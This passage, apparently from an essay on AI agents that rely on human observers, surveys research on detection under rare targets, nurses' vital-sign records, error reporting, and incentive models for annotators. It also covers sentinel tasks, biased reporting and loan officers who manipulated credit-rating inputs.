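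In an earlier study by Gur and colleagues (2003), *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, radiologists' accuracy hardly changed as abnormal cases became rarer. The two results are compatible despite the apparent contradiction, because Gur's group measured how well radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones, whatever level of suspicion they required before calling an image abnormal. Wolfe and colleagues concluded from a later series of experiments that rarity mainly changes that required level. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they say "yes", so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, even though they see just as well.

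Answering "no" more readily when targets are rare would be sensible if all mistakes were equally serious, because a doubtful target then usually turns out to be nothing. But it can mislead an agent that measured the observer's error rates under other conditions. Take the miss rates of 7% when targets are common and 30% when they are rare, and assume for simplicity that false alarms stay at 3%. The likelihood ratio of a "no" is then 0.07 / 0.97, or about 1/14, when targets are common and 0.30 / 0.97, or about 1/3, when they are rare. Suppose that after a long run of routine questions, where targets are rare, the agent has a special reason to think that the target is as likely to be present as absent. The observer doesn't know this and answers as usual. If the answer is "no", an agent that tested the observer on a balanced set of examples will believe there is a 7% chance that the answer is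 wrong, when the real chance is 24%.

Whether this happened in Austin depends on what the assistant had been seeing. If robotaxis mostly send questions about buses whose lights aren't flashing, "no" is nearly always the right answer, and we should expect assistants to miss some of the buses whose lights are. If the cars send questions mainly when the lights are flashing, rarity can't be the explanation. Waymo would have to publish the proportions of "yes" and "no" answers to settle it.

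Wolfe's group tried several ways to make volunteers more willing to say "yes," without success. Short bursts of practice with feedback on each answer, in which targets were common, did work, and the benefit lasted into the stretches where targets were rare. Employers can get a similar effect by mixing test items with known answers into the real ones.

### Everyone breathes 20 times a minute

Nurses on hospital wards have long supplied readings to a scoring rule. They record a patient's vital signs, and a chart or computer turns these into a score that determines whether a doctor should come. Machines measure pulse and blood pressure, but on many wards nurses still have to count breaths by watching the patient's chest.

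Semler, Stover and colleagues (2013), in *Flash Mob Research*, checked these counts by sending doctors in training around several American hospitals on a single day to count the breathing of several hundred patients. Of the rates in the hospital record, about 72% were either 18 or 20 breaths a minute. Of the rates that the doctors counted, about 13% were. Badawy, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) found the same peaks at 18 and 20 in the records of nearly 37,000 hospital stays in Texas, in a paper called *Is Everyone Really Breathing 20 Times a Minute?*

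Rounding explains only a little of this. A nurse who counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can record only 16, 20, 24 and so on, and one who counts for 30 seconds and doubles can record only even numbers. Neither method would favour 18 and 20 so heavily over 16 and 22. More likely, many staff glance at the patient, see nothing alarming and write down a normal number. Skipping the count is strictly shirking, but it is close to honest error, because they have looked at the patient and recorded roughly what they believe.

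Recording a favourite number does most patients no harm, but it can lower a patient's score if the true breathing rate belongs in a higher scoring band. In the National Early Warning Score used in British hospitals, which the Royal College of Physicians revised in 2017, a breathing rate from 12 to 20 scores 0 points, 21 to 24 scores 2, and 25 or more scores 3. A total of 5 requires an urgent review. A patient with a temperature of 38.5°C (1 point), a pulse of 95 (1 point) and a true breathing rate of 26 (3 points) scores 5, so a clinician should come urgently. If the nurse records the breathing rate as 20, the total is 2, which requires only another set of readings within four to six hours.

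An overall accuracy figure would hide this problem, as it would for the airport screener. Someone who always writes 18 will be close to the truth for most patients on most days, but furthest from it for the patients who are getting worse.

### Learning from when nurses look

The same records can also reveal a nurse's worry, which may not be apparent from the measurements themselves. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check more often, including at night, and to add comments that nobody required. Collins, Cato and colleagues (2013) found in *Relationship Between Nursing Documentation and Patients' Mortality* that patients with more of these optional entries were more likely to die.

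Members of the same group built this into a warning system called CONCERN. It estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from the timing and frequency of nurses' entries, and shows the result to doctors and nurses as green, yellow or red. In *Real-time Surveillance System for Patient Deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) tested it in a year-long trial covering 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units across two American health systems. They randomly assigned whole units to use it or to carry on as before.

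Patients on the units with the system had a 35.6% lower risk of death at any given moment of their stay, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 22% to 47%. Their stays were also shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, probably because doctors acted on warnings sooner, although such a rise is usually a bad sign.

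This is a large effect for software that only reads the record, so some caution is sensible. Staff knew which units had the system, and the trial tested the warnings together with everything people did in response to them. However, death is hard to misjudge, and randomisation makes it unlikely that healthier patients account for the whole difference.

CONCERN avoids several of the problems above. The nurse acts as a sensor without having to write a report or answer yes or no. CONCERN also keeps some of the doubt that would be lost in a single number, and it works even if the recorded breathing rate is 18 every time.

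The signal may stay useful even when nurses know about it. Nurses in the trial could see the colour on the screen, and the system still helped over a year. They also had little reason to manipulate it, because raising a patient's score means taking the time to make extra entries, and the result is a doctor's attention, which a worried nurse wants anyway. If worried nurses did raise scores this way, it might even improve the system.

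The danger increases if hospitals use the score for something else. A short-handed unit would gain by recording more if managers allocated staff by the number of red patients, and some nurses would record less if they were judged by that number. Even without such incentives, a hospital could spoil the signal by ordering hourly checks for everyone, because frequent checks would no longer mean that anyone was worried. A red warning might also make nurses check more often, and the extra entries could then keep the warning red. The trial was not designed to test any of these situations.

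### Who gets the blame

Unlike an instrument, an observer who realises a minute later that the answer was wrong can tell someone. Whether people report their mistakes depends partly on what happens to them afterwards.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) gave one reason for silence in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems a person often takes the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even when that person had little control over what happened. One example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes although the control room had given them misleading information.

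The best-known later case is from 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had not been watching the road as she was supposed to, so the blame was at least partly deserved, but it was divided very unevenly between her and Uber.

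Case histories like these can be selected to fit the idea, but it also has some experimental support. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people to judge crashes involving cars in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the human more. A remote assistant shares less control than those drivers did, and it isn't known whether people would judge one the same way.

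In Austin, the blame has not fallen mainly on the assistant so far. Most accounts mention the assistant's one-word answer, including *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). But the school district, the regulator and Markey have all directed their demands at Waymo, and nobody has published the assistant's name. Waymo also says its software makes all the driving decisions, which makes it hard for the company to blame the assistant.

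How the company itself responds to mistakes may matter more for candour. In its letter to Markey, Waymo promises "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by retraining before the person can return to live work. This makes sense as a way to keep someone who has misunderstood a rule from repeating the error, but it also gives assistants a reason to keep quiet about errors nobody else has noticed. Aurora says in its letter that it investigates how an error came about and may change its tools as a result, and it promises not to retaliate against employees who report safety concerns. Both companies were writing under political scrutiny, and neither letter includes data on how many mistakes people report.

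### Protection for people who own up

Aviation has the longest experience with this problem. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American pilots, set up a programme for them to report their own mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received well over a million reports.

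A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes the names before it shares the contents. If the FAA learns of the error another way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will not impose a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or any pilot the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

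The number of reports shows that many people will describe their own mistakes if it is safe and useful for them to do so, but not how many would have done so anyway. A change in Danish law in 2001, which made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment, comes closer to a test. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, describes a rise from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year afterwards. An increase in mistakes is very unlikely to account for a rise that large. But the same law also made it an offence not to report, so protection can't explain the whole rise, and many of the new reports probably concerned minor events.

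In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units and found that the better-led teams had more errors on record, not fewer as she had expected. The most plausible reason is that nurses in those units were less afraid to mention errors, so more came to light. The sample is tiny, but the result gives principals a reason not to rate observers by the number of mistakes they admit, since that rewards them for staying silent.

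Self-reports can't give an error rate either, because nobody knows what share of events people report. NASA itself cautions against using its database to estimate how common an event is for this reason. Self-reports are useful mainly for explaining mistakes that a log only records. Waymo logs every exchange between a car and an assistant, so a log can show that the assistant answered "No" at a certain second. Only the assistant can add that the picture was dark, or that the question seemed to be about a different vehicle.

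## Why would an observer stop looking when a machine decides?

The nurse who glances at a patient and writes down 20 breaths a minute skips the count because counting takes time and the result is nearly always unremarkable. Letting a machine decide can add two more reasons. People may make less effort to find things out when they have no say in what happens next. And if the machine already has an answer that is usually right, someone who copies it will earn almost as much as someone who checks it.

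These two mechanisms can occur separately. A remote assistant may have no authority over the car but also no AI answer to copy. An annotator may make the final decision on every label and still accept whatever the AI suggests.

### Authority and the motive to find out

Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave the standard account of authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects without knowing at first which are good, and choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it tends to go to whoever has the information, because a boss who knows nothing will usually approve what an informed subordinate recommends. If the boss often independently learns which projects are good and overrules the subordinate, much of the subordinate's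 research is wasted, so the subordinate does less of it.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put an AI in the principal's place. The AI discovers the projects' values with probability E, and the worker does so with probability e, which is also the worker's effort. The worker and the principal prefer different projects. The worker gets only a fraction β of the full benefit from the principal's favourite, and the principal gets only a fraction α from the worker's.

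If the worker decides, the worker gains 1 − Eβ from one more unit of effort, because without that effort the worker could still fall back on the AI's recommendation. If the AI decides, the gain is 1 − E, because the worker's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing. The worker therefore never tries harder when the AI decides than when the worker does, and usually tries less.

Suppose that effort costs the worker e²/2, a favourite project is worth 1 to either side, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The formulas then give these results:

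| How often the AI finds the answer | Effort if the worker decides | Effort if the AI decides | Principal's payoff if the worker decides | Principal's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

An AI that finds the answer 80% of the time leaves this principal worse off than having no AI, whether the AI or the worker decides. If the AI has authority, it must find the answer about 89% of the time for the principal to break even. The working paper concludes from an example with this cost of effort that the AI should always have authority, but that conclusion seems to result from an inverted fraction. The paper's formulas for effort and payoff imply that the worker should decide in the two middle rows.

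The top row is the closest to a person who serves as an AI agent's sensor. If no camera covers the loading bay, the agent can't find the answer by itself, so it will act on the observer's report. The observer therefore has as much reason to look as someone with formal authority would. In this model, the motive weakens when there is a good chance that the report will make no difference.

The model also assumes that the worker benefits from a good decision. That is plausible for a warehouse employee who will have to help free a stuck truck. But a stranger who photographs a shopfront for $10 gains nothing from what the agent does with the photograph, so by this reasoning only pay or conscience could affect that person's effort, not authority over the decision.

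People may care about authority for its own sake, though. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had volunteers play for real money in a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model. Many subordinates put in less effort than would have earned them the most, and people in control put in more. A principal who relies on the model may underestimate how much effort is lost when people have no say.

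### Loan officers who gained authority

The best field evidence comes from people who gained authority rather than from people who lost it to a machine. In 2002 and 2003, after China joined the World Trade Organization, many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority over lending. Qian, Strahan and Yang studied the effect in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (*Journal of Finance*, 2015). A bank's internal risk rating of a borrower is a report in the sense used here, since it summarizes what the bank's staff have found out. After the change, the ratings predicted loan outcomes better and were more closely related to the interest rates the banks charged.

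The reform followed an outside event, so banks probably did not introduce it because their officers were already improving. The ratings were also more predictive when the loan officer had worked longer with the branch president who approved the loan. This fits the idea that people gather more information, or pass on more of it, when they expect someone to use it.

However, the reform also made officers more accountable for their loans. Someone who will take the blame for a bad loan has a reason to look harder even without any new power, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. The difference matters for AI agents, because a principal can hold observers responsible for their reports while leaving every decision to the software. If accountability produced most of the improvement in China, that arrangement would keep most of the benefit. (Loan officers may also alter a borrower's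 data to get a loan approved, but that is misreporting, not a failure to look.)

### When the AI is nearly always right

An annotator who checks AI-generated labels has the authority that an observer at a loading bay lacks. Many labelling platforms now show the annotator an AI's label, such as a box around a pedestrian, to accept or correct. Accepting takes one click whether or not the annotator has looked at the picture.

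In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. If an AI makes one mistake in a hundred decisions, a conscientious checker will find nothing to correct in the other 99, and the employer has to pay enough to make looking for that one mistake worthwhile. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a rational employer might respond: put off adopting the better AI, use it without checks and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

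*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, by Yin, Su and Li, proves a more general version. Its model works as follows:

1. The AI's answer is wrong with probability p.
2. The annotator chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the principal can't see. Effort has a cost c(e), and each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before.
3. If the AI is wrong, the annotator notices and corrects the mistake with probability q(e). Extra effort helps less and less, and full effort catches every mistake.
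4. If the AI is right, or the annotator misses its mistake, the AI's answer stands.

The final answer is therefore wrong with probability p(1 − q(e)). If the principal pays R for each correct answer, a little more effort raises the annotator's expected pay by Rp times the improvement in q. The annotator stops adding effort when this gain equals the cost of the extra effort.

In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so the annotator chooses e = pR. To keep effort at 0.5, the principal must pay 5 per correct answer if the AI errs 10% of the time, and 50 if it errs 1% of the time. The effort costs the annotator only 0.125 in both cases. The principal spends nearly all the money on answers that the AI would have got right anyway.

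Yin, Su and Li prove that if pay is linear in the number of correct answers and the annotator cares only about average earnings, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the effort required. Spot checks don't lower this minimum, because a principal who checks a tenth of the answers and pays ten times as much for each one found correct spends the same on average.

They also consider every other rule under which more correct answers never reduce pay, such as a bonus for reaching 99% accuracy or payment for agreeing with other people. The lower bound on expected pay is then μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)), where μ describes how much the annotator values an amount of money. If every dollar is worth the same to the annotator, the bound is C log(1/p). This rises much more slowly than C/p, but it still grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. When the error rate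 falls from 10% to 1%, log(1/p) doubles while 1/p grows tenfold.

### Fines, batches and the fear of dismissal

The proof of the logarithmic bound requires one fixed pay rule to sustain the observer's effort at every possible AI error rate. The bound may not apply to a principal who knows the AI's error rate and can choose a rule to suit it.

Suppose the AI errs 1% of the time, and the principal pays a single bonus for a batch of 100 answers if all are correct. In the simple case above, a bonus of about 82 keeps effort at 0.5. The annotator earns the bonus about 61% of the time, so the expected cost is roughly 0.50 per answer, compared with 49.75 under payment per correct answer. If the batches get longer as the AI gets better, the cost per answer needn't grow.

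The scheme is hard to apply because the principal has to find out whether all 100 answers are correct, and a principal who could do that easily would hardly need the annotator. It is also harsh, because an annotator who makes exactly the required effort still loses the bonus in 39% of batches.

Both bounds also assume that pay can't be negative. If the principal could pay a fixed 0.375 per task and fine the annotator 50 for each wrong answer, the annotator would again choose an effort of 0.5 when the AI's error rate is 1%. The expected fine would be 0.25, and the remaining 0.125 would just cover the annotator's effort. But a single fine would exceed the fixed pay for 130 tasks, and few people would accept such terms or be able to pay.

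The threat of dismissal can work like a large fine, but only if the job pays clearly more than the person could get elsewhere, so the principal has to pay higher wages. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds in a model of investment projects that better AI can increase this extra pay, because a project becomes more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks. The threat is probably weak on a site like RentAHuman, where hardly anyone has steady work to lose.

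### Planted errors

Yin, Su and Li's own solution is to mix sentinel tasks in with the real ones. These tasks have known answers, and a person who copies the AI will fail them. The principal replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one in a random share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b each time the annotator corrects it.

Extra effort now raises the annotator's expected bonus by ρb times the improvement in q. In the simple case, effort is e = ρb, which no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5. The annotator catches half of the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task.

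| To keep effort at 0.5 | AI errs 10% of the time | AI errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pay per task, if paid per correct answer | 4.75 | 49.75 |
| The same, per AI error corrected | 95 | 9,950 |
| Expected bonus per task, with planted errors | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same, per AI error corrected | 5.3 | 53 |

Planted errors are far cheaper because the principal pays the bonus only for work that the AI couldn't have done. But the cost of correcting each real error still rises tenfold when the AI makes a tenth as many, because even a careful annotator finds few mistakes when there are few to find. A principal who would lose less than 53 from an error should leave it uncorrected, even before counting base pay and the cost of preparing the planted tasks.

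Labelling companies have long used ordinary test questions with known answers. These don't have the same effect if the AI usually answers them correctly, because someone who copies the AI will pass nearly all of them.

A principal can make sentinel tasks by altering the AI's answers or by reusing old mistakes that someone caught. Old mistakes look natural because they are real. But they cover only the kinds of error people have already noticed, so annotators get no practice or reward for finding the kinds everyone has missed.

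In simulations with survey data, the scheme needed about 80% less money than the comparison methods to estimate an average with the same precision. The annotators were also simulated and followed the formula for effort, so the result shows that the statistics work if people respond to the bonus, but doesn't test whether they do. Yin, Su and Li also simulated annotators who responded only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the principal expected, and the scheme still beat the alternatives.

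### When people can spot the test

The scheme fails completely if annotators can recognise a planted error before making any effort, because they can then work on those tasks and copy the AI on the rest. If they can only partly tell, their effort depends on how likely they think the current task is to be a test.

If the planted errors are so crude that annotators recognise four out of five at a glance, only about 1% of the remaining tasks contain a planted error. Effort on these tasks falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, so annotators catch about 10% of the AI's real mistakes instead of half. But they correct every planted error they recognise, so their test score rises from 50% to about 82%. A principal who looked only at the test scores would think the annotators had become more careful.

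Yin, Su and Li reply that people usually can't tell an answer is a planted error without checking it. This is convincing for a subtle factual mistake in a long text, where finding the mistake takes nearly all the effort. It is less convincing for a box drawn around an empty piece of road, which people can see is wrong at a glance.

Airports have used planted tests on a large scale since about 2000. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who sees it presses a button and learns that it was fictional, while one who misses it also gets a message. Supervisors can use the scores for training and assessment.

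These screeners traditionally had no AI answer to copy, but they could be right almost every time by clearing every bag. Real bombs are so rare that "no threat" is correct more often than almost any AI. Paying screeners for overall accuracy would therefore give them almost no reason to look. Projected images give them a reason, and also make threats appear less rare, which should reduce the misses that rarity causes.

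Projected images, like any planted test, can be recognized as tests. Screeners will learn the pictures if the library is small, and an inserted object may look slightly wrong against the real contents of the bag. High scores then show that screeners are good at spotting projected images, which is some, but not strong, evidence that they would spot a new kind of bomb.

Screeners can also find out about a test from other people. In 2006 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported on covert tests at San Francisco's airport, in which testers tried to carry forbidden objects through the checkpoints. Staff had followed the testers on foot and on surveillance cameras and warned the screeners. Nobody can warn screeners about a projected image if the software picks the bag at random.

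### How much people slacken in practice

The models assume that people weigh every bit of effort against money, so it matters whether real people behave at all like this. In an early test, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job applications with a better AI, a worse one or none, assigned at random. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. According to a summary by D3, a Harvard institute that studies AI in business, the proposed explanation is that people stop gathering their own information when a tool appears highly reliable.

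The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because AI has improved so much since. The loss of attention probably still happens, but it matters less for accuracy when the AI is better than the person. A recruiter who copies an AI that is right 99% of the time will do very well. The recruiters in 2022 did worse because they stopped contributing their own judgment when it could still have improved the results.

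*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examined more closely when people put in less effort. In its online experiment, participants judged whether claims were true, with or without an AI's prediction. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), the plan for the second round, called for 2,000 people to each assess eight claims in each of several conditions. The researchers could then compare the same person's answers with different information, so differences in skill between people wouldn't distort the result.

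Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. So the same people can rely on an AI too much when deciding how hard to look and still trust it too little in their answers.

The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's prediction in those cases added almost nothing. This policy also lowers the payment needed to maintain effort. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of all cases, but every error falls in the 5% of cases where it is unsure. It then errs in 20% of the cases people see. In the simple model, the payment per correct answer that keeps effort at 0.5 falls from 50 to 2.5. Wharton makes the same point when it recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak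 at others.

Sending people only the cases where the AI's confidence is low depends on that confidence being reliable, because nobody will look at its confident mistakes. A principal could also send people a small random sample of the confident cases, but the contracting paradox applies fully to that sample, so some of the cases would have to be sentinels.

Even experts who check carefully may concentrate on what the AI has marked and overlook what it has left out. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians labeled medical terms in patients' notes. They generally learned when to rely on the software. But when it had filled in the labels beforehand, they accepted some they should have rejected and added fewer of their own. This was a small laboratory study, but it suggests that principals should also plant omissions,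 by deleting a correct label and rewarding annotators who restore it.

People also reduce their effort at different points. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who can do a task themselves, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. In their model, a small difference in ability can determine whether a worker does the whole task or delegates all of it, because the gain from delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates.

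With the paper's illustrative numbers and a worker of medium speed, better AI also raises the ability a worker needs for any checking to be worthwhile. If the AI improves from 65% to 95% accuracy, the worker has to be seven times as good at spotting errors, because there are only a seventh as many to spot. An average across workers may therefore combine some who have stopped checking altogether with others who check as well as ever.

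### Checking an answer or going to look

Annotators check the AI's output, whereas an observer at a loading bay supplies a fact that the agent doesn't have. The observer can still guess, and the same formula applies if p is the chance that the best guess is wrong. If the bay is clear half the time, p is 0.5, and a payment of 1 per correct report is enough to keep effort at 0.5. If the bay is clear 99% of the time, the principal again has to pay 50. Any question with a predictable answer therefore causes the problem, even without a good AI.

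An agent can make its questions more predictable by revealing what it expects. Unlike "What is in the bay?", "Please confirm that the bay is clear" gives the observer an answer to copy. Sales forecasting involves a similar trade-off. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Lu and Tomlin (2025) found in a model that giving managers a machine's prediction may reduce the effort they put into their own forecasts.

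A study of radiologists showed another advantage of keeping the AI's guess hidden. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* adds that the AI, working alone, outperformed about three quarters of them. Giving radiologists patient information that the AI lacked did help.

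The radiologists went wrong partly because they treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. But when a person goes to the bay without knowing the agent's guess, the agent can properly combine that person's report with its own evidence.

Hiding the agent's guess doesn't stop an observer from asking a different AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarise texts had used a language model. Using one is easiest when the whole task is on a screen. A chatbot can't find out whether a van is parked in a particular bay this afternoon, but it can make a guess sound like an observation.

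Planting tests is harder in the physical world than in a labelling tool, where a planted error takes a line of code. Few principals will park a van in a bay to see whether the observer mentions it, but they can ask about places whose state they already know from a camera or a recent visit, as long as the obvious guess is wrong. For example, an agent that pays people to phone libraries and confirm their opening hours could include a library that has just changed its hours but not its website, so that anyone who copies the hours from the website fails the test.

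The principal also has to check reports quickly. Someone else can still check a mislabelled picture a month later, but a van that an observer reports in a bay will have left by then.

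## When do observers report whatever gets the decision they want?

Some observers look carefully but care a great deal about what the agent decides, unlike shirkers, who usually care only about being paid. A warehouse worker may want the truck to come today because they have tomorrow off, and a shop employee may want the agent to order a better coffee machine. Observers can also have a stake in the decision because of bribes, threats or the fear that honest reports will train a machine to replace them. But ordinary self-interest is enough to distort reports, and economists have studied this problem for over forty years.

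### What a biased observer can still say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed person who sends a message to someone whose decision affects them both. Sending the message does not itself change either side's payoff. Suppose a caretaker inspects a roof for an AI agent that sets the repair budget. The damage can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The agent wants the budget to match the damage. The caretaker wants it 0.1 higher, and the agent knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the budget and what that side wanted.

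Exact numbers won't work here. If the agent believed them, a caretaker who saw damage of 0.4 would report 0.5. An agent that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the caretaker would report 0.6, and so on.

Vaguer messages can work. Suppose the caretaker says only "minor" or "major", with the dividing line at x:

1. After "minor", the agent knows that the damage is between 0 and x, so its best budget is the middle of that range, x/2.
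2. After "major", its best budget is (1 + x)/2.
3. A caretaker who sees damage of exactly x must like both budgets equally. Otherwise, people who saw slightly more or slightly less would switch messages.
4. That caretaker wants x + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two budgets, at (1 + 2x)/4. This gives x = 0.3.

The budgets are then 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "major". A caretaker who sees damage of 0.25 would like a budget of 0.35. Reporting "minor" results in a budget 0.20 too low, and reporting "major" results in one 0.30 too high. The caretaker therefore does best by truthfully reporting "minor", because the only exaggeration available is a large one.

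A third message would not work. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the general rule for an observer biased in the opposite direction. Reversed for the caretaker, the rule requires each range to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would have widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small w is.

For a bias of b, the cutoff between the two messages is 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 0.25. At that bias or above, the caretaker would say "major" whatever the roof looked like, so the agent should ignore the report.

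These are the best cases. As Dean points out, it is always equally consistent for the caretaker to say anything at all and for the agent to ignore it.

### Letting the observer decide

If a biased report loses so much detail, the principal might do better to let the observer make the decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this is often true. A caretaker who controls the budget sets it 0.1 too high every time, but at least it follows the damage closely. In the roof example, the average squared errors from the principal's point of view are:

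| Caretaker's bias | Messages that survive | Agent decides after a report | Caretaker decides | Caretaker decides, up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | none that inform | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Dessein's condition is that the conflict of interest must not be too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In this example, giving the caretaker unlimited control is better up to a bias of about 0.29. The last column shows the results with a spending limit of 1 minus the bias, which helps most when the bias is large. Dessein found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

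Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that asking the observer can also be better than handing over the decision if the observer knows only part of the facts, or if the principal has private information or doesn't know how biased the observer is. An AI agent with cameras and sales records has information that the caretaker lacks, so the table probably makes handing over the decision look better than it would be. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* gives another exception, in which the report passes through a go-between with the opposite bias.

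People also tell the truth more often than the simplest versions of the theory predict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof had volunteers play managers and workers in a game with four possible situations. In three of them, the same project was best for both, but in the fourth, each side's favourite was nearly worthless to the other. Workers almost always told the truth in the first three and distorted it mainly in the fourth. The experimenters suggest that a few trusting managers help keep the messages informative, because a worker who may be believed has a reason to preserve what the messages mean.

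### Loan officers who tried again

In these models, people can say anything without a direct penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as one extreme and facts that people can hide but not falsify as the other. A loan application falls between the two, because a bank employee can type in any figure but may later have to produce a document to support it.

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers entered the customer's details, and software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the software rejected the application. The officer could not overrule the rejection but could change the details and ask for a new rating. The 5,634 officers earned bonuses of up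 to a quarter of their salary. These bonuses depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid.

In one application from May 2009, an officer entered a request for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The application was rated 12, which failed the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and lowered the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which failed again, so the officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

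Berg and colleagues measured how common this was by comparing applications on either side of the cut-off. A customer whose first rating is 11 is much like one whose first rating is 12, so typing mistakes should be about equally common. If officers retry much more often at 12, the cut-off is the likely reason. The bank also moved the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009 because of the financial crisis, and the jump in retries moved with it.

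| | Cut-off at 14 (2008) | Cut-off at 11 (from 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tries when the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average number of tries when the first rating just failed | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults within a year among loans finally rated at the cut-off, after one or two tries | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| The same, after more than two tries | 12.2% | 10.1% |

The retries alone don't prove that anyone lied, since an honest officer also has more reason to look for mistakes after a rejection than after an approval. This would bias the data a little even if every correction were true, because mistakes in the customer's favour would go uncorrected. But if the corrections were true, customers whose details were changed should have repaid about as well as others with the same final rating, and they didn't. The first rating also predicted default better than the change from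 first to last, which is hard to explain if the later figures were more accurate.

Other details support this. Loans defaulted more often when the officer had spent less time on each try, and when the changes had reduced the customer's debts or costs. Adding income requires a salary certificate, but an officer can reduce debts just by leaving one out, so officers seem to have falsified the figures that were easiest to falsify.

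*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that manipulation was widespread and that loan officers with poor results manipulated more towards the end of the year. It estimates that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

### Volume pay without false figures

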